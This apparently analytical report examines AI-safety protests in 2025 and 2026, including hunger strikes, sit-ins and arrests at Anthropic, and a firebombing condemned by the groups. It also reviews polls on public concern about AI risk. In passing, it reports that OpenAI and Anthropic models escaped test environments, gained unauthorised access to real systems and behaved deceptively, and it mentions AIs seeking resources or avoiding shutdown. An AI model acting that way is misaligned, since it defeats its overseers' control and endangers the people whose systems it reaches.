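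One of Stop AI's most visible moments came in November 2025, when a member of its legal defence team served a subpoena on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, while he was on stage at a San Francisco theatre with the basketball coach Steve Kerr. This made national headlines, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. The action blocked nobody, but Stop AI's blockades contributed to the attention it received, because they led to the arrests and the trial that Altman was called to.

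### The hunger strikes of 2025

On 1 September 2025, Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco that lasted 30 days. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that he was taking electrolytes and vitamins but no calories. He wanted the company to "immediately stop their reckless actions" and repair the harm it had done.

Trazzi began his week-long strike outside Google DeepMind in London a few days after Reichstadter started. In *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, he asked the company's managers and staff to do everything they could to stop the race to more powerful AI. Neither company stopped, but Trazzi says in *The hunger strike to stop the AI race* that some DeepMind employees supported him internally and that The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News covered the protest.

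He also got to explain the problem in a first-person article, which Briefly's *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London* summarises. He warned that AI able to automate its own research could build successors beyond human control. A passer-by would have learned much more from the article than from a sign.

During his strike, Trazzi told a sceptic he was fairly confident it would do more good than harm. He later offered his 22-minute documentary about the strike as his best follow-up. The film can show who noticed the strike, but not what they thought of the cause afterwards.

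By March 2026, Trazzi was speaking for Stop the AI Race, which organised an orderly march of nearly 200 people past the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The marchers wanted the companies' chief executives to commit publicly to a conditional pause, according to *Nearly 200 Protesters Demand AI Development Pause in San Francisco* (2026), which summarises a local television report. Trazzi had moved from an extreme tactic to a moderate one, the order that Feinberg's team suggested, but nobody knows how many of the marchers came because of his strike.

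### Threats and violence

The threat behind OpenAI's lockdown in November 2025 allegedly came from Sam Kirchner, Stop AI's other co-founder. According to Fortune, callers told police that he was threatening to go to the company's offices and "murder people". He had allegedly assaulted another of the group's leaders during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter from the group in 2025.

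On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, about an hour later at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down, and prosecutors charged him with attempted murder. The Next Web (2026) reported that he had written online that he feared AI would lead to human extinction. There was a shooting at Altman's home two days later, but it would be wrong to attribute it to an opponent of AI without evidence of the motive.

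Both protest groups condemned the attack and explained how they knew of the suspect. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he had joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, one of which moderators had warned him about. He had no role in the group and had attended none of its events. Stop AI said he had asked on its own forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was firmly told yes, and stopped posting.

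News coverage linked the attack to the movement anyway. Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026) called the suspect an "AI doomer" in its headline, and two days later the magazine described PauseAI and Stop AI as anti-AI groups "facing questions". But both Fortune and OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) included PauseAI's denial. Some readers probably first heard of PauseAI through this coverage of a firebombing.

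Holly Elmore, PauseAI's American leader, was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when the attack happened. She faced questions about it when she landed, and told Fortune that people were using the connection to smear her group. PauseAI has a rule against breaking the law, but its open forum was enough for people to link it to the attack.

People disagree about whether the groups bear any responsibility. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticises the groups, blames their talk of imminent extinction, which she thinks can radicalise anxious young people even without calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, says it is easy to conflate people who want regulation or a pause with people who want to destroy technology. PauseAI argues that without peaceful movements, desperate people would act alone. The Moreno-Gama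 case doesn't settle the disagreement, since he found two groups that rejected violence but, if the charges are true, their warnings did not stop him.

### From marches to the Anthropic listing

Protests grew in the second half of 2026. In July, hundreds of people walked from OpenAI's headquarters to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as Hunter reported in *Photos* (2026) for the local news site Mission Local. In September, about two dozen people rallied outside Dreamforce, a technology conference in the city. Torrez covered the rally for the television station KTVU in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026).

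On 20 October, a new group called Irreplaceable held a walkout to "freeze AI" in 50 American cities and college campuses. Its founders included climate activists and leaders of civil rights groups and unions. According to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco. They wanted a pause in AI development so that the public and Congress could set limits on it. Signs included "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers", so passersby might not have connected the protest with extinction.

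More than 100 people rallied outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading in the largest public offering on record. Many called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design or build their own successors. Speakers included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September. Around noon, dozens of people sat or stood in the doorway, and private security could not persuade them to leave, according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026). Police arrested four of them that afternoon, including Reichstadter. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reported that each would get a ticket and a court date.

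Four days later, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike outside the same building. He said he would stop if any one of eight conditions was met, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Some were very ambitious, such as a treaty halting AI development. The easiest for Anthropic to meet was adding a notice to its products headed "AI might kill everyone". Few companies would agree to that, although it is a much smaller request than Reichstadter's in 2025.

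On 2 December, Callender was on the tenth day of his hunger strike. A second protester joined him for a planned four-day fast, and on Thanksgiving several others sat with him around a table of empty plates. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not immediately respond to Gizmodo's request for comment.

On 21 November, PauseAI held what it called its largest rally so far, in London, to demand a moratorium on advanced AI. The attendance figure of about 1,000 may be PauseAI's own estimate. On 5 December, hundreds of people followed giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg from the BBC to Downing Street. Police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026), published on the specialist site Auton AI News, reports both protests.

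The second march was only partly about AI risk. Extinction Rebellion organised it with Pull The Plug, which complained in its announcement of misinformation, surveillance, copyright theft and environmental damage, and asked for regulation and more democratic control. Some placards read "Stop AI before it stops us", but counting everyone there as a supporter of a pause would exaggerate the movement's size.

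### Coverage per participant

Nobody seems to have counted the articles or searches that followed these protests, the way Social Change Lab counted articles after the Grand National. The best available comparison is a partial list of the outlets that covered each protest.

| Protest | People | Tactic | Outlets included |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2025 | At least 3 | Locked door and sit-in | FOX LA, San Francisco Chronicle |
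| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 1 | Hunger strike | The Verge, The Telegraph, Sky News |
| San Francisco, March 2026 | Nearly 200 | March | ABC7 |
| San Francisco, July 2026 | Hundreds | March | Mission Local |
| Dreamforce, September 2026 | About 24 | Rally | KTVU |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 24 | Walkout | KQED |
| Anthropic, 19 November 2026 | Over 100 | Rally and sit-in | KQED, KTVU, Mission Local |
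| Anthropic, from 23 November 2026 | 1, sometimes joined by others | Hunger strike | Gizmodo, TechSpot, Tom's Hardware, Mission Local |

Hunger strikes receive far more coverage per participant. If the 60 people who protested against Google DeepMind in June 2025 had received as much coverage as Trazzi's hunger strike did three months later, he would still have received 60 times as much per person. But his strike took a week of his time, so his advantage per day falls to about nine to one, even if the part of a day each protester gave is counted as a full day. Few people are willing to go on hunger strike, and a second or third strike may seem less newsworthy.

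The case that blockades attract attention is much weaker. Stop AI blocked roads and doors for months without becoming well known even in San Francisco, while hunger strikes and a subpoena, which obstructed nobody, got national coverage. This suggests reporters responded more to sacrifice or surprise than to disruption.

News outlets also covered small, orderly protests, which counts against the premise that only disruption makes the news. KTVU in September and KQED in October each covered a protest of two dozen people. By then AI was a much bigger story than in 2023, and one protest coincided with a large conference and the other with a national day of action. A similar group might have been ignored without such an occasion.

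The effect of arrests is clearer in the November protest. Police arrested four of the more than 100 people there, yet Mission Local, KQED and Focal News all put the arrests in their headlines. KTVU's headline, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026), did not mention them. The sit-in therefore seems to have changed the focus of most of the coverage, but the protest might have been covered anyway, since KQED and KTVU had recently covered much smaller protests where no one was arrested.

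Most of these outlets are local or write about technology. Readers of Gizmodo and TechSpot are probably more likely than average to have heard of AI risk already. Coverage by the Telegraph and Sky News is better evidence that a protest reached people like the passer-by, but no poll measured whether such people learned anything from it.

### Whether the coverage explained the risk

Newspapers mentioned Just Stop Oil's demand less often as the group became famous. A few articles can't show whether the same is happening with AI protests, but several of them did explain the protesters' concerns. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) defined recursive self-improvement and quoted Anthropic's statement that it could come "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". Pho pointed out that the company's share prospectus had warned of "catastrophic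 or existential risks to humanity".

AI safety protesters can quote the companies they target in support of their case, which few other protesters can do. A reader who distrusted the protesters in the doorway could still see that the company agreed with part of what they said. This weakens the first-impression view's assumption that newcomers have only the protesters to judge the cause by, at least when a journalist quotes the company.

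TechSpot's report on Callender covered the reasoning in the most detail. It explained that each improved AI system might be better at making the next one, and that systems with very different goals might all find it useful to gain resources or avoid shutdown. It also mocked him a little, remarking that some of his conditions for stopping sounded "pretty sensible". Readers could understand AI risk better after reading the report but think less of Callender.

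Other articles covered the protesters in more detail. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, a feature from October 2026, opens with a PauseAI volunteer who has put her degree on hold because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. She says she cries about it "a few times a week". Some readers will find her sincere and others alarming, but they won't learn from her distress how AI could kill anyone. The article soon moves on to jobs, artists and data centres.

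An orderly protest can also get the risk into a headline, especially if an expert supplies a striking number. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026), a report on a September protest at Downing Street, led with an Anthropic researcher's estimate rather than with the campaigners. By contrast, KTVU's summary of the Dreamforce rally said only that people had come to express "their disapproval of artificial intelligence", without giving their reasons.

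Reporters can also lump different causes together. KQED's summary of 19 November described protests in San Francisco and New York "over AI risk". But according to *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026), the New York protesters who tried to block the Nasdaq building were mainly worried about pension funds buying overpriced AI shares and about Anthropic's military work. Police also arrested at least four people there, so a casual reader could easily have attributed those arrests to the campaign against recursive self-improvement.

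### Too friendly or too extreme

Some supporters thought the San Francisco protest was not forceful enough. In *The pro-Anthropic protest* (2026), Tadepalli praised its turnout and energy but complained that it was "way too friendly to Anthropic". One sign read "What did METR see?", referring to an organisation that tests AI models. Another cited Anthropic's earlier statement that it wouldn't push the frontier. A speaker shouted "shut it down!" to cheers, then took the microphone back to explain that this meant only recursive self-improvement.

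Tadepalli thought this would look to a reporter like a "family squabble", and that the public wouldn't see an emergency if the protesters sounded reluctant to call it one. The complaint about the signs is convincing, because a passer-by who has never heard of METR learns nothing from a joke about it. The complaint about reporters is less convincing, because KQED and Mission Local both conveyed the demand and the fear of catastrophe. Tadepalli's post also doesn't mention the sit-in or the arrests, which were not friendly.

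The protesters also had a reason to be gentle, since many of them know people at Anthropic, and staff who share their concerns could put pressure on the company from inside. Tadepalli quotes a New York Times opinion piece saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged staff to stop listening to outside activists, which suggests that some of them were listening. Tadepalli replies that sympathetic employees would understand a harsher protest. Tadepalli helped organise a 2022 strike by graduate students at the University of California and found that professors did not take it personally. But the strike did not target professors in the way that this protest targets the people building AI at Anthropic.

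A blunter message would not necessarily require more disruptive tactics, since a speaker can call for a complete halt to AI development at a legal rally. A disruptive protest can also be hard for outsiders to understand, for example if people sit in a doorway with a sign that only engineers understand. Campaigners who want outsiders to grasp the danger could start by changing their signs, which is a much smaller sacrifice than getting arrested.

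The argument over tactics continued in December. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026), Pho described a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. Outsiders may see that gap as a sign that the advocates don't believe their own warnings. But PauseAI's members can believe the warnings and still think a blockade would make a halt less likely.

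## What has raised public concern about AI risk: events, experts or protest

Most Americans were already telling pollsters that AI worried them before protesters sat down in Anthropic's doorway in November 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey from late September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, splits that figure into 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned, and concludes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. That conclusion reads a little too much into the answers, because the question was about systems that "could potentially" threaten humanity, and someone who had never thought about it before the pollster called could easily have said "somewhat".

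The question also measured concern rather than salience, which depends on how AI compares with other issues.

### Where AI ranks among other issues

AI's rank among voters' concerns depends heavily on how pollsters ask about it. Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 midterms approach economy is front and center* (2026) reports answers to an open question about the one issue voters wanted candidates for Congress to discuss. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, describes a Navigator Research survey on policy priorities. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) gives figures from two October polls, one by Gallup and one by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago.

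| Poll (2026) | What people did | AI | Top issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, July | Named one issue in their own words | Under 4% | Economy, 29% |
| Navigator, September | Named policy priorities | 16% | Far higher for the cost of living |
| AP-NORC, October | Picked the issues most important to their vote | 35% | Economy, 85% |
| Gallup, October | Rated each issue separately | 30% "extremely important" (data centres only) | Economy and health care, 50% each |

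Pew Research Center (2026) shows only answers that at least 4% of voters gave, and AI is not among them. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) lists the economy, health care and the war with Iran as the top issues in Gallup's poll. The 50% figure comes from *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices* (Khatib, 2026), which ranks them in the same order and apparently describes the same poll.

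Hardly anyone names AI, unprompted, as the one issue candidates should talk about, but over a third say it is one of several issues that affect their vote.

AI's importance to the public has also been rising fast. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds*, an April 2026 report on a survey by Blue Rose Research, puts AI 29th of 39 issues, above guns, climate change and abortion. AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue. Navigator's 16% was more than double its figure for December. Congressional staff seem less convinced that AI matters to voters. When Punchbowl News asked senior staffers in April which three issues would matter most to voters, 93% included inflation and the cost of living, and 6% included AI or data centres.

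All of these rankings are about AI in general, and much of the worry behind them has little to do with AI risk. Nearly four in five people in the Blue Rose survey worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. Saad (2026) reports in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Jones (2026) found in *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* that seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. Even in the Quinnipiac poll, people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity.

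"Low salience" is therefore out of date for AI in general, which was a second-rank but rising issue by the 2026 midterms, though it probably still fits AI risk. The 35% in the AP-NORC poll includes people thinking of jobs, electricity bills or schoolwork, so the share who had human extinction in mind must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. A pollster could measure that share by listing AI risk separately from AI in general.

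### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents change what governments discuss. He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or shows that greater harm is possible, in a particular place or community. By his definition, officials and the public also learn of the event at almost the same time, which helps small groups because officials have not had time to play the problem down.

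Birkland also found that events have more effect when a group is ready to use them. Congress had argued about oil spill legislation since the 1970s and passed a law in 1990, the year after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska. Environmental groups were already organised and could press for the law. Hurricanes often do far more damage, but no comparable movement exists to make demands after them.

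John Kingdon, another political scientist, explained the American policy agenda as the meeting of three streams: problems that people think the government should address, proposals that specialists have already worked out, and politics, including elections and the public mood. Somebody may be able to join all three during a short period that Kingdon called a policy window. He thought a disaster seldom puts an issue on the agenda by itself, and more often confirms something people already suspected.

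In this account, protesters could be the organised group that has a demand ready when something else goes wrong. A protest could also be the sudden event itself, but this is less plausible because a dozen people in front of a door do little harm and reveal no new danger.

### When concern rose

Pew has the most useful long-running question, on whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, but it is about AI in general. In the spring of 2023, the pollsters YouGov and Ipsos (for Reuters) asked more directly about dangers to humanity. The best source on the public's priorities at the end of 2025 is AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), in which people named up to five issues for the government to work on.

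| Date | Possible cause | A poll taken soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT | Pew, December: 38% more concerned than excited (37% in 2021) |
| March 2023 | An open letter asked AI companies to pause for six months | YouGov, April: 46% concerned that AI could end the human race |
| Early May 2023 | Geoffrey Hinton left Google and warned of AI's dangers | Reuters/Ipsos, May: 61% thought AI could threaten humanity |
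| Late May 2023 | Leading researchers and company heads signed a statement on the risk of extinction | Pew, August: 52% more concerned than excited |
| October 2025 | Scientists and celebrities called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe and the public wants it | AP-NORC, December: AI not among the main priorities reported |
| April 2026 | Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability | Pew, June: 52% more concerned than excited |
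| Summer 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models had broken out of tests | Navigator, September: 16% named AI as a priority |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic | Quinnipiac, September: 73% concerned about human survival |

Pew's figure rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023 and has barely changed since. In those months, millions of people tried ChatGPT for themselves, and prominent scientists said in the news that they were frightened of it. PauseAI held its first protest in Brussels towards the end of that period, and can hardly have affected American opinion.

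The YouGov and Reuters/Ipsos polls both came before PauseAI's first protest. The gap between their results is probably due more to wording than to Hinton, because "threaten" is a much weaker word than "end". But even the lower figure means that nearly half of Americans would already have said they were concerned about AI wiping out humanity. This is the best evidence that concern about AI risk can spread without protest.

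AI's importance relative to other issues seems to have risen later, mostly in 2025 and 2026, while Pew's measure stayed flat. Perhaps the share of worried people hardly changed, but those people began to rank AI higher among their concerns. Pew's question would also not capture a change from slightly to very concerned. The most likely reason for the rise is that AI has started to affect people directly, or is becoming "obtrusive" in Zucker's terms. A copywriter who has lost two clients to a chatbot, or a family that has just learned a data centre will be built nearby, can see that AI matters without hearing it from an expert or a protester.

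This second rise is harder to attribute to expert statements. Hinton and Prince Harry signed the October 2025 statement, but when AP-NORC asked about priorities six weeks later, people mostly named the economy, immigration and health care. AP-NORC's summary covers only the more common answers, so it may not show a small increase for AI. The rise that Blue Rose measured must also have come mostly before Anthropic announced Mythos, since Gizmodo reported the rise that same month.

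The disclosures of summer 2026 come closest to Birkland's definition. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped from testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The news was sudden and suggested that worse could happen, but unlike an oil spill, the incidents had no obvious victims for television to show. Navigator's survey came after the disclosures, but it measured the change since December, nine months earlier, so we can't tell how much of the increase followed them.

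### An insider's resignation compared with a protest

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026, after three years of research at Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" and that some people working on AI thought it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Huamani reports that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

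No AI protest has come near that. PauseAI's largest rally drew about 1,000 people, although a fairer comparison would include everyone who read about the rally, and nobody has counted them. The figure of 100 million for Coxon is probably too high, because X counts views, and somebody who scrolled past three of his posts may count three times. People who use X are also more likely than most to follow AI already. Still, if only 10 million separate people saw his posts, he reached more people than the evening news does on most nights.

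Coxon also had more credibility than an unknown protester because he had seen the work he was describing. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. A resignation can show sincerity, as a hunger strike does, but it also suggests that he knows what he is talking about. The first-impression view predicts that such a messenger will do better with newcomers, and the reaction is consistent with this.

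Insiders still have critics. Some sceptics think AI companies advertise the danger to make their products seem powerful, and Coxon felt he had to deny that his warning was a "marketing stunt". Within two days, the conservative site Townhall had published *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026), under a headline saying that the story had become "a lot more complicated". Protesters at least avoid the suspicion of marketing, since few people would think a hunger striker was promoting Anthropic.

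How long the attention lasted is less clear, but attention can fade quickly even after a massacre. In June 2022, soon after a gunman killed children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, 55% of American voters rated gun policy extremely important. Four months later, that figure had fallen by 17 points (Gallup, 2022). Attention to a series of posts on X probably fades just as quickly. In October 2026, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026), but this can't show whether the resignation had changed anyone's mind.

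Protest may be more useful for keeping such a story going. Coxon's resignation would have been old news by November without a protest, but he spoke at the rally outside Anthropic ten weeks after he resigned, which gave reporters a new reason to mention him. The rally gained a speaker who had worked for the company, and it took place on the day of the share listing, when reporters were already paying attention to Anthropic. The protesters did not create either advantage.

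Protest may also influence staff at AI companies, some of whom seem to pay attention to activists. If a protest ever persuaded one of them to resign in public, the resignation could reach more people than coverage of the protest itself. There is no evidence that this happened with Coxon, and polls of the public would be unlikely to detect this kind of influence.

### Why timing cannot prove cause

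Timing can rule out some explanations but, as with the climate protests, it can't show which of several events in the same weeks raised concern.

In September 2026, it was hard to trace public concern about AI to a single cause. In the week that Coxon resigned, the United Nations human rights chief called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety. Senator Bernie Sanders then promised a bill to pause AI development, and protesters rallied in San Francisco and London that month. Quinnipiac interviewed people from 24 to 27 September, and its 73% figure could reflect any of these events, the summer's disclosures, or none of them. Because it is a single reading, it also can't show whether concern had risen.

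The possible causes of public concern also share a cause, which is that AI kept improving. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a much more capable model than the original ChatGPT. The open letter asking for a pause on anything more powerful came out eight days later. People using GPT-4 may have become worried at the same time as the experts, without having heard of the letter. Later protests also followed new products and incidents. Their turnout has grown, but protest seems more likely to be a result of public concern than its cause.

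A daily poll on AI risk would allow proper event studies, including studies of protests held in quiet weeks. Current polls on AI are so infrequent that they allow only a much rougher judgement.

### Whether attention would have come without protest

Public concern about AI in general would almost certainly have risen without a protest movement. The biggest rise came before there was one, and jobs and data centres are good explanations for the later rise in the issue's importance to the public. Local campaigns against data centres may have contributed, but they are mostly about water, noise and electricity bills.

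Most of the attention to AI risk would probably have come without protests. Hinton and the open letter introduced many people to the issue in 2023, and Coxon's posts seem to have reached far more people than any protest. This weakens the view that radical protest helps by drawing attention, which is strongest when a cause would otherwise get none. It also weakens the view that protest shapes people's first impression of the cause, because a blockade can't have been many Americans' introduction to a danger that most of them already say concerns them.

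Most people seem to agree with the cause but don't treat it as a priority. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies even if the standards slowed development, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71% preferred candidates who wanted stricter limits on AI. Event studies suggest that protest raises the issue's priority only slightly and briefly.

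Protesters may have given politicians a demand to take up, an effect that polls don't measure. Sanders announced his plan for a pause the day after Coxon's posts, citing "the very people building this technology". PauseAI had been asking for a pause for more than three years. In Kingdon's terms, the resignation may have opened the policy window, and the campaigners may have had the proposal ready. But the 2023 letter had also asked for a pause, and Sanders had proposed a moratorium on data centres in March, so he might have reached the same position without the protesters.

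## What people already picture when they hear of AI risk, and what protest adds

Many of the Americans who told YouGov in April 2023 that AI might end the human race had probably never read an argument for that view, but they could picture that outcome because they had seen it in films. Likewise, a passer-by who has never heard anyone seriously say that AI could cause a catastrophe can truthfully tell a pollster that he has heard "nothing" about the risk, and still think of *The Terminator* when he reads a protester's sign.

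A schema is an existing mental picture that people use to interpret new information and fill in what they haven't been told. Someone who gets a wedding invitation expects a meal and speeches, even if the card mentions neither. A sign that reads "AI could kill us all" leaves out how, when and why, so passers-by will fill those gaps with what they already have in mind.

### The stories people know

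*Scary Robots*, a British survey by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal published in 2019, asked 1,078 people about AI, 85% of whom had heard of it. It presented eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four frightening, and asked respondents whether they had come across each one, how they felt about it and how likely they thought it was to come true.

| Frightening story | Had heard it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
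|---|---|---|---|
| Machines replace people in jobs, relationships and socialising | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Computers become more powerful than people | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| People come to prefer AI's company to other people's | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| People become more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 12% |

Three years before ChatGPT, the idea of computers overtaking people was already familiar to many, and only 16% thought it unlikely. But the wording, "more powerful than us", didn't mention harm, so some people may have thought of a chess computer rather than hostile robots.

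It is harder to show that films gave people these ideas. Most people have seen films about AI. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, which fits the way films usually show AI. More men than women knew the story about powerful computers (48% and 39%), perhaps because writers long aimed science fiction at boys. Yet only 14 people mentioned fiction, and just two named *The Terminator*. The researchers didn't ask people where their ideas came from, so films could have much more influence than these counts suggest. To measure it, researchers would have to compare people who had seen the films with similar people who hadn't.

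People also rarely think of this picture as a real danger unless prompted. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), British adults listed the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century. About 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and similar weapons.

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate scenarios from a list of 71. The public saw more risk than the experts did. In the five-country survey that Trippenbach and colleagues use, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. *UK Compass*, a report based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, concludes that the public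 "has already made up its mind on AI". A former teacher in Lancashire told its researchers, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." She might already distrust an AI company before she reads the signs of protesters blockading its door.

The passer-by is therefore new to the argument about AI risk, but already familiar with technology companies and the idea of dangerous machines. This slightly weakens both the view that protest raises attention and the view that it creates stigma. He learns less from a blockade than the first view implies, and the protesters only partly shape his first impression.

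### When the picture helps and when it harms

The picture people already have of AI risk helps them grasp the danger at once. "AI could kill us all" needs much less explaining than Just Stop Oil's demand did, even if people get the details wrong.

The picture people already have of AI risk seems to help most when a real event resembles it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which people used a dial to react to a message as they heard it. The first script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found it fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. The second script replaced the warnings with one of the escapes disclosed that summer, in which an OpenAI model had hacked other systems and behaved deceptively. Most participants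 had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They mentioned *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*, but no longer dismissed the danger as far-fetched.

The second script mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, so the film titles are not surprising. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds and doesn't say how many people took part. The result justifies a proper experiment, but it can't show how much of the change came from the incident.

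The picture can also do harm, because a danger people know from films can sound like fiction. Trippenbach and colleagues worry that killer robots and charismatic heroes make an AI takeover seem to belong with "superhero villains" rather than policy. The films also misrepresent the argument. In *The Terminator*, the AI Skynet hates people and hunts them with armed robots. According to *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016), serious writers on AI risk worry more about an *indifferent* AI, and critics often attack film plots instead of what these writers say.

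Few people openly dismiss AI risk as science fiction. Rethink Priorities asked Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and analysed the reasons given by the 31% who disagreed.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% |
| AI isn't a threat yet | 22% |
| People will stay in control of AI | 9% |
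| AI isn't capable of causing harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |

The last row covers only about ten people, but films may have influenced some of the other answers too. One person couldn't see how AI could wipe us out "without a physical body", and others thought it was harmless because it had no consciousness or emotions. These are good reasons not to fear a film AI like Skynet, but much weaker reasons not to fear a program that copies itself onto other computers without feeling anything.

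A second picture is of the protesters as a doomsday cult. *Big bang, low bar* quotes critics in *The Washington Post* who said that claims about extinction "sound closer to a religion than research". Street protesters are more likely than professors to draw this comparison, because people have seen men with signs about the end of the world before, and those men were mostly wrong. The comparison may already affect news coverage. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how news articles and tweets discuss AI, lists "doomsday" among the words closest to the topic of campaigns on existential risk. But "autonomous weapons" is on the same list, so some of those articles were probably about military robots.

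### What one sign makes prominent

News coverage makes some features of an issue more prominent than others, an effect called second-level agenda-setting. This process begins with what the protesters choose to show. For example, a hunger striker might sit outside an AI company with a sign that reads "Day 10 without food. Stop racing to build AI that could kill us all."

| Feature | Where it appears | What the passer-by may think |
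|---|---|---|
| Extinction | "Could kill us all" | Killer robots, or a doomsday preacher |
| Speed | "Racing" | Somebody is in a hurry |
| Company recklessness | "Racing", and the company's door behind her | They care about money, not safety |
| Self-improving AI | Nowhere | Nothing |
| Jobs | Nowhere | Nothing, unless he already worries about his own |
| Her sacrifice | "Day 10 without food" | She means it, or she needs help |

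A reporter then chooses among these features again. The headline "AI hunger striker enters tenth day" would focus only on her sacrifice, much as violent protests in Wasow's study led to headlines about riots. Readers would learn that she cared a great deal about something related to AI, but not what it was.

She could change the sign to "Stop building AI that builds itself". That is closer to what many campaigners now want to ban and sounds less like a film, but the passer-by may not see the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues expect this idea to be hard to grasp because people underestimate how fast something grows when each improvement speeds up the next. A sign about jobs would be easier to understand, but it would raise awareness of a different problem.

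### Which features move people to act

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 and published the results that November. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly selected messages and chose the one that would do most to make them act, for example by signing a petition, and the one that would do least. They saw each message about three times on average.

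Messages about jobs ranked first, followed by those about children. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second-last in most groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons did moderately well, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest people.

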